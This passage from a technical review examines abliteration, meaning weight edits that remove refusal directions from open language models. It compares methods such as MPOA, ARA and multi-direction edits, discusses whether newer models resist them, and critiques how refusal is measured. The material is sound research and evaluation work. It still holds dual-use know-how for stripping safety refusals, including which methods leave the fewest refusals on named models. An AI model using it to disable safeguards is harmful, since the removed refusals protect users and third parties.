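ρ = (‖rᵀW_trained‖ − ‖rᵀW_edited‖) / (‖rᵀW_original‖ − ‖rᵀW_edited‖).

This ratio is 0 if training restored none of the strength that the edit removed, and 1 if it restored all of it. It averaged about 0.01 for the fine-tuned refusal edits. Glass and colleagues conclude that training restored the behaviour by another route and left the edit in place.

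This is plausible, but the ratio can be low even after a targeted recovery along the same direction. Suppose rᵀW was originally (100, 1), and the signal that a request is harmful arrives only through the second input. The edit sets rᵀW to (0, 0), and fine-tuning then changes it to (0, 1). The ratio is 0.01, as in the experiments, yet the matrix again writes the harm signal along r at full strength.

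Glass and colleagues also found that training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones. This fits the example but doesn't show that the models refused in this way. Glass and colleagues didn't try removing r again and counting the refusals, which would help settle this and show someone repairing a model whether a second edit along r could remove the returned refusals.

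### Whether better edits make repair unnecessary

Labonne responded to the drop in performance by training the model further. In *Projected Abliteration*, Lai cites the same drop as a reason to change the edit. If a cleaner edit does no damage, the model needs no further training to recover its performance.

The results for newer edits mostly support this. Young's 42 main edited models had no repair training, and their average capability scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. None of the norm-preserving edits came close to the largest loss. A repair would have to be very gentle to be worth the risk of causing new damage or bringing back refusals.

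Some individual losses were larger than the averages. One ARA edit of OLMo-2-32B lowered a programming score by 13.2 points, and the corrected edit of Gemma-4-31B caused a far larger loss. These models would suit a controlled test of repair, but Young didn't train them further.

A different edit may also avoid such losses, so that they don't need repair. In Young's earlier comparison of four tools, the largest fall and the largest rise on GSM8K both came from editing Yi-1.5-9B, but with different tools. The study didn't match the tools on how much refusal they removed, so the edit that raised the score may simply have removed less.

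Norm preservation is also meant to limit damage, not to remove leftover refusals. In the comments under *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration*, one practitioner described making this kind of edit to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, then training it further because it still occasionally objected to requests. The practitioner said the training stopped the objections but gave no refusal rates. Lai replied that fine-tuning is a well-established way to reduce damage from ablation. But the practitioner's main goal was to make the model comply more, and even an edit that preserved capability perfectly could need further training for that.

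### Edited models that were also trained

Extra training makes published models harder to compare because their labels don't always disclose it. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* found from the weights that four of its 23 versions were full fine-tunes, not pure abliterations. Someone who treated all 23 as edits would attribute any gains or damage from the fine-tuning to abliteration.

Even if all four fine-tuned models were among the 15 versions that beat the original on GSM8K, 11 of the other 19 also did, so the finding that an edit can raise this score doesn't depend on the fine-tuned models.

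Abliterlitics identifies two of the 12 versions in the larger Gemma comparison as trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. One raised the attack success rate from 21.0% to 79.5%. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 3.6 points, but no other capability score fell by more than 1.8. Only some of the direct edits preserved capability this well, so counting this adapter as a direct edit would make abliteration look less damaging than it was.

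*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) warns that a published edited model may also differ from the original in its prompt template, the standard text that software places around each request. A changed template can alter the answers even if the weights are identical. To rule this out, the researchers compared each edited model's template, tokenizer and configuration files with the original's, and checked the final prompts token by token.

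## Whether removing refusal requires more than one direction

Each extra direction that an editor removes risks more damage, so it matters whether one is enough. Arguments about this often run four claims together:

- Many different directions affect refusal.
- The activations that lead to refusal vary along many dimensions.
- Those dimensions do different jobs in the model.
- An editor has to remove several directions to stop refusal.

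The other claims don't imply that removing refusal requires removing more than one direction. To show that many directions affect refusal, researchers often remove each one separately and check that refusal falls, as with refusal cones. But if removing any one of them is enough, there is no need to remove several.

### When one direction is enough

Removing one dimension may be enough to stop refusal, even if two dimensions have different functions. Suppose a model refuses only when a "harmful" signal and a "decline" signal are both above 1, and harmful prompts raise both to 3. Setting either signal to zero stops the refusal.

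Removing refusal requires more than one direction when either of two signals can cause refusal alone and different prompts activate different signals. Suppose violent requests are at (3, 0), fraudulent ones are at (0, 3), and the model refuses if either coordinate is above 1. Ablating a direction (u₁, u₂) of length one leaves violent requests with a first coordinate of 3u₂² and fraudulent ones with a second coordinate of 3u₁². These add up to 3, so at least one is 1.5 or more, and the model still refuses at least one kind of request whichever direction is ablated. But if every harmful prompt were at (3, 3), ablating the diagonal direction would remove both signals.

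So the answer depends on how later layers combine the signals and on which signals each prompt activates. Counting directions doesn't reveal either.

Finding an effective direction far from the usual one also doesn't show that removing refusal requires more than one. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026), researchers controlled refusal with a trained rotation that moved activations far from the difference-in-means direction. They don't conclude that one direction is insufficient, because two unrelated directions in 3,584 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a cosine similarity typically about 0.02 in size.

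### Different refusals with a shared direction

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained harmful prompts, while others contained prompts that were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

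Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. At the strength reported for Gemma, the model refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Differences between directions are hard to detect when the model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues found that the directions had broadly the same trade-off at weaker settings too. The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals. For example, the direction from prompts that treated the model as human made the model stress that it wasn't human.

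Their removal test is more directly relevant to abliteration. They ablated each direction in turn, then one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets. The table gives the share of previously refused prompts that the model no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 separate directions | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Best of the 11 separate directions | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
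| One direction from the mixture | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

One direction therefore removed most refusals in all three models, provided it was computed from varied prompts. If every pair of the 11 directions had a cosine similarity of 0.5, each direction would have a similarity of about 0.74 with their average. Ablating that average would leave each set's own difference in the residual stream at about two-thirds of its original length. So much of the variation between types of refusal can probably remain without making the model refuse.

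The separate directions did surprisingly badly, though. Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% it achieved on Gemma in this test. The mixed direction also left 13% to 31% of refusals in place, and the researchers didn't test whether removing a second direction would eliminate them.

### Measuring how many directions control refusal

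Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Up to that number, each extra direction should improve control, and beyond it control should level off. They require this both when adding the directions, which should cause the behaviour, and when ablating them, which should stop it. Incoherent responses count as failures, so breaking the model doesn't count as stopping refusal.

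In tests on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, ablating one direction was enough to remove ordinary safety refusals. Ablating two, three or five gave little or no improvement, and on Qwen, ablating three or more began to make the answers incoherent.

On Llama, averaging the differences and taking their first singular vector both worked, but principal component analysis was less effective, possibly because it subtracts the average difference before looking for directions. In the earlier example of hacking and fraud prompts at (3, 1) and (3, −1), this removes the shared first coordinate and leaves only the second. Someone editing a model with principal component analysis might therefore wrongly conclude that no single direction works.

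Wang and colleagues also studied refusals caused by instructions to refuse everything. Five directions couldn't control these reliably. On Llama, ablation had little effect, and on Qwen it made many answers incoherent. They conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer geometry.

That may be true, but they measured these directions at the end of the response, after the model had already refused or answered. The directions may reflect the text just written more than the decision to refuse. Someone editing the model also has little reason to remove this behaviour, since a model that refuses when told to is following its instructions.

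### A dominant direction with smaller ones feeding it

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found several directions with different jobs in a model where removing one still stopped refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training. They then fitted a map from the activations before this training to those after it,

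x_after ≈ Wx_before + b.

If training had only added a constant, W would be the identity matrix I. The singular vectors of W − I therefore show the directions in which training changed the activations beyond a constant shift, starting with the largest change.

Pan and colleagues found that removing the largest direction at a late layer eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. Removing a smaller direction at a middle layer stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks, but it still refused the others. Other small directions responded to signs of fiction or role-play. The researchers also traced contributions between layers and found that some of these directions strengthened or weakened the dominant one later in the network.

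This suggests that several detectors feed a common refusal signal. Removing one detector stops only the refusals that depend on it, while removing the common signal stops them all. Someone who measured directions only in the middle layers could find several and miss that removing a single direction later in the model is enough.

These results come from a case study of one model and cover only what the extra training changed. Llama 3.1 had already learned to refuse plainly harmful requests, and that earlier training may have worked differently.

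### Refusal in the written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a refusal can also persist in that text, which remains in the model's input as it continues. Yang, Meier and colleagues tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that refused all 100 of their harmful prompts. They subtracted a multiple of the difference-in-means at one layer and varied how they handled the reasoning.

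| Direction subtracted during the answer | Reasoning | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten with the direction subtracted | 94% |
| No | Rewritten with the direction subtracted | 48% |

The original reasoning helped maintain the refusal. Yang and colleagues conclude that both the residual stream and the reasoning carry refusal, so steering the activations alone is less effective.

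But abliteration changes the weights that produce both the reasoning and the answer, so the 94% result is the closest match to abliteration. In that test, one direction was enough for almost every prompt, even though the reasoning also carries the refusal signal. The experiment used steering on one model, so a weight edit might work less well.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which also reasons before answering, is a better counterexample. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing a direction measured at the end of the prompt stopped only 4% of refusals on new requests while keeping the answers coherent. Removing a direction measured at the last token of the reasoning stopped none. Removing a direction averaged over the reasoning stopped 88%, but only by making the text incoherent.

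The experiment shows that three particular directions failed to remove refusal in this model. The paper concludes that no single direction does, but one learned by optimisation might still work. The paper also cites evidence that refusal in OLMo 3 is distributed across attention heads. This doesn't establish the number of directions, since many heads can write along the same one.

### How training could change the answer

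In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets proposes a reason why refusal might be concentrated in one direction in some models and spread out in others. Models often learn from refusals that nearly all begin the same way, such as with "I". For a training example whose refusal begins with token t, the gradient at the final layer is

g = Wp − w_t,

where w_t is the output vector for that token and Wp is the average of all the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Training moves the activation against this gradient, and so towards w_t. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful prompt gets a push towards the same vector. Varied openings push different prompts in different directions.

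Labunets measures this variety with stable rank, which is close to 1 when one direction dominates. For the first words of the training refusals, it equals 1/f, where f is the share that begin with the most common word. The stable rank is therefore 1 if all the refusals begin with "I", 4 if four first words are equally common, and 2 if half begin with "I", however varied the rest are.

To test whether this affects abliteration, Labunets fine-tuned copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The copies differed in how many different first words their refusals used (1, 4, 8, 12 or 16), and each run stopped once the model refused at least 60% of the questions. With more first words, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and ablating the difference-in-means direction reduced refusal less.

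This is good evidence that the training data can make one particular direction less effective. It doesn't show that removing several directions would work better, because Labunets didn't try that. He also computed each direction from the same prompts he used to test it.

Stable rank can't be the whole explanation either. Labunets compared published versions of an OLMo model from successive training stages. The version after supervised fine-tuning had a refusal direction and stable ranks similar to those of the later versions, but ablation reduced its refusals much less.

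### What would settle the question

Young's comparison comes closest to a direct test. It includes two edits that use one direction (the plain difference-in-means edit and MPOA) and one that uses four directions from a self-organising map. All three had the same number of search trials and the same cap on first-token KL. The table gives the share of held-out harmful prompts that each edited model still refused.

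| Model | Plain edit, one direction | MPOA, one direction | Map, four directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.4% | 3.9% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.3% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 73.8% | 45.2% | 65.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.1% | 40.4% | 67.8% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 33.5% | 3.6% | 27.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 68.3% | 65.0% | 41.7% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 32.8% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 28.5% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
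| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 13.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54.6% | 18.0% | 21.9% |

The map edit, which removes four directions, beat the plain edit on all ten models. This advantage may have nothing to do with the number of directions, because the map edit also restores row lengths and the plain edit doesn't. MPOA, which restores row lengths but removes only one direction, beat the map edit on seven of the ten models.

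MPOA and the map edit differ by less than four points on the two Mistral models and the two small Qwen models, well within the variation between repeated searches. On the other six models they differ by at least 20 points, and MPOA does better on five. The map edit does better on Olmo-3.1-32B, which is the strongest evidence here for using several directions, although that result comes from one search per method.

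Extra directions may still be useful despite MPOA's wins. A multi-direction edit could set the strength of all but one direction to zero, so with the right directions and an unlimited search it should never do worse than a single-direction edit. The map's directions may have been worse, or 100 trials may have been too few to tune the map edit's settings. MPOA also removes the harmless mean from its direction, but the map edit doesn't.

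A decisive experiment would vary only the number of directions removed from one model. The same method would find one, two, four or eight directions, and every edit would treat the harmless mean and the row lengths the same way. The single direction should be the best that optimisation can find, because the failure of a difference-in-means direction doesn't rule out other single directions. Each edit would get the same number of trials, and repeating the searches with different seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

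The researchers would then compare edits with equal divergence over whole answers to harmless prompts, since first-token KL can miss serious damage. A refusal judge not used in the search would label the responses to held-out harmful prompts. The researchers would also add random directions to the best single direction to measure how much of any gain comes from general disruption.

If removing several directions consistently left less refusal than removing one at the same divergence, and replacing the extra directions with random ones didn't, then removing refusal that thoroughly from that model would require more than one direction. Repeating the experiment on two copies of a model, one trained on uniform refusals and the other on varied ones, would test whether the training data determines whether more than one direction is needed.

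## Whether newer models are harder to edit

Olmo-3.1-32B, the model on which removing four directions clearly beat removing one, is also much harder to edit than its predecessor, OLMo-2-32B, which was released nine months earlier. After MPOA, Olmo-3.1-32B still refused 65.0% of the held-out harmful prompts, while OLMo-2-32B refused 3.6%. This fits Weidmann's claim that directional edits fail on the latest models. The Mistral Small results don't fit it, because the newer model, also released nine months after its predecessor, refused slightly less often after MPOA than the older one did.

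Young designed the study behind these figures to test Weidmann's claim on five pairs of older and newer models.

### Five pairs under one set of rules

Four pairs come from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with models of 22 to 32 billion parameters. The fifth is a pair of small Qwen models. The newer model in each pair appeared 9 to 23 months after the older one.

Young edited every model with three directional methods (the plain edit, MPOA and the four-direction map edit) and with ARA, and also edited the small pair with Jacobian-space ablation. Every search had the same number of trials and first-token KL cap of 0.1, and every selected model answered the same 972 held-out prompts.

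Young predicted that the newer model in each pair would keep more refusal after every method, and that ARA would lose less of its effect on newer models than directional edits would. The table gives the change in refusal from the older model to the newer one, in percentage points.

| Pair | Unedited | Directional edits, average | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
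| Gemma-2-27B to Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B to Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 to Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The first prediction failed, because in each of the four larger pairs at least one method left no more refusal on the newer model than on the older one. Directional edits left an average of 12.8 points more refusal on the newer models, but most of that difference comes from the OLMo pair. Without it, the average is 4.7 points.

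The OLMo pair best matches Weidmann's account. The two unedited models refused about equally often. On the older model, ARA did worse than MPOA, leaving 13.3% of prompts refused. On the newer model, ARA left 10.8% refused, compared with 65.0% for MPOA.

ARA also did better on the newer Gemma, where 0.6% of refusals remained after the edit, compared with 26.6% on the older one. The average refusal rate for directional edits rose slightly from the older model to the newer one, but only because the plain edit failed outright on Gemma-4-31B. Without the plain edit, that average falls slightly. A looser KL cap wouldn't have helped the plain edit, since the search found no version that noticeably reduced refusals until first-token KL passed 3, thirty times the limit.

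The Qwen models show the opposite pattern. ARA left 6.1% of prompts refused on the older model and 40.4% on the newer one, while MPOA's refusal rate rose from 3.9% to 14.0%. Qwen3.8-27B is the most recent model in the study, so ARA should have done best on it if recency favoured ARA.

### Models that refused more to begin with

In three of the five pairs, the unedited newer model refused at least 13 points more than its predecessor. A newer model could therefore refuse more after an edit just because it refused more to begin with.

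Correcting for the models' original difference in refusals by subtracting it can mislead. Suppose an older model refuses 60 out of 100 prompts, a newer one refuses 90, and an edit removes nine-tenths of the refusals from each, leaving 6 and 9. Subtracting the original gap of 30 from the remaining gap of 3 gives −27, which makes the newer model look much easier to edit, although the edit worked equally well on both.

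This seems to have happened with Mistral Small, where the subtraction changes the directional result from −1.2 points to −19.2. A better measure is the share of the original model's refusals that remain after the edit, which is 10% for both models in the example. Young found that this share was 43.4 points higher for the newer OLMo model after directional edits. In the other three large pairs, it changed by less than seven points in either direction. It rose by 13.5 points in the small pair, but the uncertainty range includes zero.

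### Repeating the search

Young ran the main searches with only one random seed. Using a second seed on the small Qwen pair changed refusal by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, which also changed the comparison between the older and newer models. The table gives the change from the older model to the newer one under each seed.

| Method | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain edit | +34.1 | +44.3 |
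| MPOA | +4.2 | +30.1 |
| Map, four directions | +9.7 | +29.6 |
| Jacobian-space ablation | +21.2 | +10.6 |
| ARA | +14.2 | 0.0 |

The directional methods left more refusal on the newer model with both seeds, but ARA's increase disappeared with the second. ARA's increase was 3.1 points smaller than the directional average with the first seed and 28.7 points smaller with the second. Someone who ran the searches with only one seed could have agreed or disagreed with Weidmann, depending on the seed.

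To judge the larger pairs, Young estimated how much a single search result varies by luck. If d is the difference between the two runs for one model and method, and n is the number of repeated searches, the estimate is

σ = √(Σd² / 2n),

which comes to 9.2 points. Comparing two models involves two searches, each with its own luck, so the variation in the gap between them is √2 times larger, about 12.9 points. Young counts a gap as larger than the noise if it exceeds twice that, or 25.9 points.

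Only 5 of the 16 comparisons in the larger pairs pass this test. They are the plain edit and ARA in Qwen, the plain edit and MPOA in OLMo, and ARA in Gemma, which passes by 0.1 points.

The test assumes that random variation is the same size at every refusal rate. It is probably smaller near zero, since a model that refuses 4% of prompts can't drop by nine points, and larger near 50%. When Young modelled the noise this way, only MPOA in OLMo passed. The repeated searches fit both assumptions about equally well. Under either assumption, the noise estimate comes from small models and is applied to models several times larger.

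Averaging the three directional methods makes the results less noisy. OLMo's 36.9-point increase is then the only change in any pair that stands out from the noise under both assumptions. Under the second assumption, even that increase doesn't stand out if the noise is at the top of its plausible range.

The OLMo result also calls for caution because the MPOA settings that Young selected for Olmo-3.1-32B came from the search's 30 random opening trials, and the 70 guided trials found nothing better. A second search might find better settings, but they would have to be much better to close a 61-point gap. The choice of judge matters less. WildGuard and the OLMo models come from the same developer, which also used WildGuard's training prompts to train both OLMo models, but the directional increase was still 32.3 points with a judge from another developer.

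### The prompts decide some of the answers

Of the 972 test prompts, 772 come from four public benchmarks and 200 are requests for malicious code from a set that Young compiled. In Gemma, the two sources give opposite results. Directional edits left 49.3 points more refusal on the newer model for the code prompts and 6.8 points less for the public ones. The overall increase is the weighted average,

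(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ 4.7.

With half as many code prompts, it would have vanished.

The OLMo increase is 45.2 points on the public prompts and 4.8 on the code prompts. Many edited models refused none of the code prompts, which limits how large a difference those prompts can show.

All four public benchmarks predate every model in the study, so developers could have trained any of these models on them. The code prompts appeared after every model except Qwen3.8-27B, so training on them is less likely, but they cover only one kind of request.

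The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. After MPOA, the newer Qwen's refusal rate was only 10.1 points higher than the older one's, but the share of its answers that a HarmBench classifier labelled harmful was 36.7 points lower. At least 37% of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful by these labels. Measured by harmful answers, all four methods worked less well on the newer Qwen, as Young had predicted for every pair. However, Young cut answers off at 512 tokens, which may have made long answers look less harmful.

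### A failed edit is weak evidence of resistance

Each of Young's figures comes from one search, so it is an upper bound on how much refusal a determined editor would have to leave in place. A model that still refuses 40% of prompts after that search might refuse only 2% after a better edit. A 2% result, however, does show that the model is editable.

These bounds can be quite loose. Edits published by other people beat everything from the controlled searches on both large Qwen models and on Olmo-3.1-32B, which had seemed very resistant to directional edits.

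Public edits also weaken the evidence that ARA does badly on the newer Qwen. A public ARA edit of Qwen3.8-27B, made with the same default settings, refused 26.4% of the prompts, compared with 40.4% for Young's edit. Using it instead would shrink the increase from 34.4 points to 20.3, which is within the noise.

Each search gives only an upper bound on the lowest refusal rate that editing can reach, so the difference between two search results doesn't bound the difference between the best possible edits. Suppose the searches leave 4% refusal on an older model and 14% on a newer one, but the best possible edits would leave 3% and 1%. The newer model would look harder to edit in the searches but be easier to edit for someone who put in more effort. Young's comparison measures how hard the models are to edit with a fixed budget and a strict limit on divergence. That is reasonable to measure,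 but it can't rank the models for editors without those limits.

With the best edit of each newer large model from either source, the refusal rate is 0.6% for Gemma-4-31B, 0.7% for Olmo-3.1-32B, 1.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and 4.0% for Mistral-Small-3.2. The Gemma edit slightly exceeded the divergence cap when Young remeasured it. Still, none of these four models is hard to edit in general, even if particular methods work poorly on them.

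### Newer models differ in more than age

Even if newer models were reliably harder to edit than older ones, that wouldn't show that developers had made refusal more robust. Qwen3.8-27B uses a different mix of attention types from its predecessor. Olmo-3.1-32B limits three-quarters of its layers to a window of recent text. Mistral Small went from 56 layers to 40, and the newer small Qwen has 4 billion parameters where the older one has 7 billion. Developers also changed the training data and the safety training, and any of these changes could affect how well an edit works.

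Young tested one explanation, the leak in post-norm models. Correcting MPOA for it narrowed the method's OLMo gap only from 61.4 to 57.0 points, so the leak isn't the main cause. Varied refusal openings may also contribute. Labunets found that they weaken single-direction edits, and this finding is especially relevant because it came from a small OLMo 2 model. However, Young didn't measure whether the newer OLMo's refusals were spread over more directions.

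A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes only its training, as *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) does with versions of one 1.7-billion-parameter model. One version learned only from text that had passed a safety filter. Others added unsafe passages rewritten as cautionary ones, labels marking harmful text, or example refusals, and a final version combined all of these. According to Young, the combined version resisted abliteration best. Safety training can therefore make a model harder to edit, at least when it starts in pretraining and the model is this small. The experiment removed directions from activations while the models ran, so editing the weights might give different results.

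### One fixed edit on 24 models

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, compared many more models but tuned the edit much less. They wanted to stop models from refusing cybersecurity requests while preserving their other refusals. They took the mean difference between harmful cybersecurity requests and educational or defensive ones on the same subjects, and removed it from up to 30% of the layers in 24 open models. They counted refusals by phrase matching on 360 harmful prompts from published benchmarks.

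Model size didn't predict how far refusal fell. It fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and not at all in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion. It fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B but only 1.4 in Qwen3-14B. The two Qwen3 models are from the same family and generation, yet the gap between them is about as large as the directional gap between the two OLMo models. The two studies measured refusal differently, but a gap this large can occur without a difference in age.

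Hadetskyi and colleagues found that training method and architecture were the best predictors. Models trained with direct preference optimisation lost a median of about 30 points, while those trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, reportedly lost 5 to 8. But Qwen3-8B, one of the GRPO models, lost 38.9. Every GRPO model in the study is a Qwen3 model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of GRPO from the effects of other features Qwen3 models share.

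I suspect the choice of prompts explains much of the apparent resistance. Petrov also matched harmful and harmless prompts by subject, and the resulting directions removed almost no refusals. When Hadetskyi and colleagues tried more general prompts in early experiments, refusal fell sharply across all subjects. The edit built from matched prompts also worked much better on requests like those used to build it. On Kimi K2, it cut refusal of cybersecurity requests from 100% to 7% on the researchers' own prompts, but only from 88% to 51% on the published ones.

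Mistral Small allows a comparison because both studies edited a recent version of it. Hadetskyi and colleagues class it as resistant, with a drop of less than one point. The next version refused only 4.0% of prompts after Young's tuned MPOA edit. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can edit models that resisted theirs, such as Mistral-Large, though those tools remove refusal on every subject.

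### Runs that would settle it

The easiest improvement is to repeat the main searches with new seeds. Averaging n searches per model reduces the variation in the gap between two models to 9.2 × √(2/n) points. With five searches per model, the variation is 5.8 points, so a gap would stand out at about 12 points instead of 26. The 31 main searches that Young timed together took 18 hours on one graphics card, so five seeds would take roughly four days, plus the time to test the edited models.

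More seeds would show whether the gaps are real under Young's rules. To find out whether newer models are harder for a determined editor, researchers would need to make stronger edits to both models in each pair, using several methods and more than one limit on divergence, and then compare the best edit of each model. Young also suggests running the public ARA settings for Qwen3.8-27B through the same process, which would show whether ARA's poor result there came from the model or from an unlucky search.

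Neither step would separate age from training. The OLMo models are the best suited for doing that, because their developer publishes the training data. Researchers could take one OLMo base model, give one copy the older release's safety training and another copy the newer one's, and edit both. If the second copy kept much more refusal after directional edits, the newer training would be the cause. If the two copies behaved alike, the newer base model would be the more likely explanation. Claims about newer models in general would still need many more than four large pairs, preferably with several successive releases from each developer.

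## How to tell whether refusal has gone

All these comparisons depend on how researchers identify refusals. They also depend on what counts as success, because an edited model can stop refusing without giving useful answers.

### More than two kinds of response

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for pancake recipes, and someone has edited it to stop refusing. The table gives six ways it might respond. The phrase search looks for phrases like "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". The judge counts a response as a refusal if it withholds the recipe.

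| Kind of response | Example | Phrase search | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with pancakes." | Refusal | Refusal |
| Evasion | "Pancakes have a long history, and a local café may serve good ones." | Not a refusal | Refusal |
| Answer with a disclaimer | "I'm sorry if you avoid eggs, because this needs two. Whisk them with flour and milk, then fry." | Refusal | Not a refusal |
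| Nonsense | "Pan the pan the pan the pan" | Not a refusal | Could go either way |
| Wrong answer | "Mix flour with a cup of salt and freeze overnight." | Not a refusal | Not a refusal |
| Competent answer | "Whisk two eggs with flour and milk, then fry in butter." | Not a refusal | Not a refusal |

The judge does better on the evasion and the disclaimer, but neither method can tell the wrong answer from the competent one.

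Judges also differ in what they count as a refusal. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its judge to count a warning without the requested content as a refusal, and a warning followed by the content as compliance. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) adds a label for partial refusals and counts each as half a refusal. If 100 responses include 20 full refusals and 20 partial ones, the refusal rate is 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on whether a partial refusal counts as zero, half or one.

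Finer categories would be more informative, but judges agree on them less. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) studied how unedited models respond to prompts that try to steer them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its judges' agreement was about 0.9 on whether a model resisted or complied, but only 0.59 when they chose between five labels. They disagreed mostly about the kind of compliance.

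Young used an automatic check for nonsense, then used WildGuard to label refusals, and counted every other response as compliance. Not all of those other responses were competent answers. For the 32 larger edited models, the HarmBench classifier labelled 75.1% of the responses not marked as refusals harmful, while WildGuard labelled 55.8% of them harmful. The responses not labelled harmful could be evasions, safe answers, or answers that reached the 512-token limit before giving anything harmful.

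The check for nonsense also made mistakes. It flagged 162 responses for long runs of one character, but a second rule cleared 119 of them, most of which were coherent code that contained long constants or drawn lines.

### Phrase matching against a judge

Young expected phrase matching to miss refusals that a judge would catch, so he compared WildGuard's labels with Heretic's phrase search, which reads only the first 100 tokens. Across the 42 edited models, the phrase search counted 0.5 points more refusal than WildGuard, which is within the margin of error.

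For individual models, though, the two differed by an average of 7.0 points. The difference was statistically significant for 25 models, and it went in both directions. Someone using the phrase search to compare two edits could therefore pick the wrong one, even though the search is about right on average.

The average looks good partly because errors on short and long responses cancel out. The table gives the share of the edited models' responses that each method counts as refusals.

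| Responses | Judge | Phrases in first 100 tokens | Phrases in whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended before the 512-token limit | 52.4% | 42.1% | 51.2% |
| Reached the limit | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.1% |

No single cut-off for the refusal search suits both shorter and longer responses. Among the shorter ones, searching only the first 100 tokens finds too few refusals, while searching the whole response finds nearly the right number. Among the longer ones, searching the first 100 tokens already finds too many, and searching further increases the overcount.

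Longer responses trigger more matches because a stock phrase has more chances to appear. If each 100 tokens of a compliant answer had a 5% chance of containing one, the search would wrongly flag 5% of answers after 100 tokens and 23% after 500. Long answers also tend to include safety warnings and disclaimers near the end.

Editing makes the problem worse because answers are usually longer than refusals. Between 11% and 35% of the unedited models' responses to harmful prompts reached the token limit, compared with 18% to 88% for the edited models. A more thorough edit can therefore produce more false matches. In the eight public edits that Young tested, the phrase search found refusal wording in 22.9% of whole responses, but WildGuard labelled only 6.4% as refusals. Of the responses with a refusal phrase, WildGuard counted about one in six as a refusal.

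### How far the raters agree

Two raters can agree often just because most responses deserve the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of responses on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if they labeled responses independently, each at its own overall refusal rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

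For the unedited models, the phrase search labelled 82.8% of whole responses as refusals and WildGuard labelled 80.2%. By chance, both would label a response as a refusal 66.4% of the time and as a non-refusal 3.4% of the time, so the chance agreement, p_e, is about 0.70. Their labels matched on 91.7% of responses, which gives a kappa of 0.73. After editing, their labels matched on only about 72%, and kappa fell to 0.39.

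Kappa can be low when almost every response has the same label. On the public edits, the phrase search and WildGuard agreed on about 79% of responses, more often than on the 42 edited models, but kappa was only 0.18 because so few responses were refusals. This effect doesn't explain the fall in kappa from 0.73 to 0.39, because raw agreement also fell in that case.

Two judge models, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.90 on the unedited models and 0.82 on the edited ones. This is some reason to trust judges over phrase matching, but two judges can make the same mistake, such as treating every answer with a long disclaimer as a refusal. Young had no human labels for these responses, so his results can't show which method is right when they disagree.

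He does cite human labels from an earlier benchmark, SORRY-Bench. Agreement with those labels, measured by kappa, was 0.37 for phrase matching, 0.61 for WildGuard, and about 0.81 for judges trained specifically for the task. WildGuard is therefore probably the better of the two methods he compared, but it is far from perfect. In another study he cites, it missed 2% of harmful responses in their original form and 12% after researchers rewrote them as stories, so an edit that changes how a model writes could change the model's score without changing which requests it complies with.

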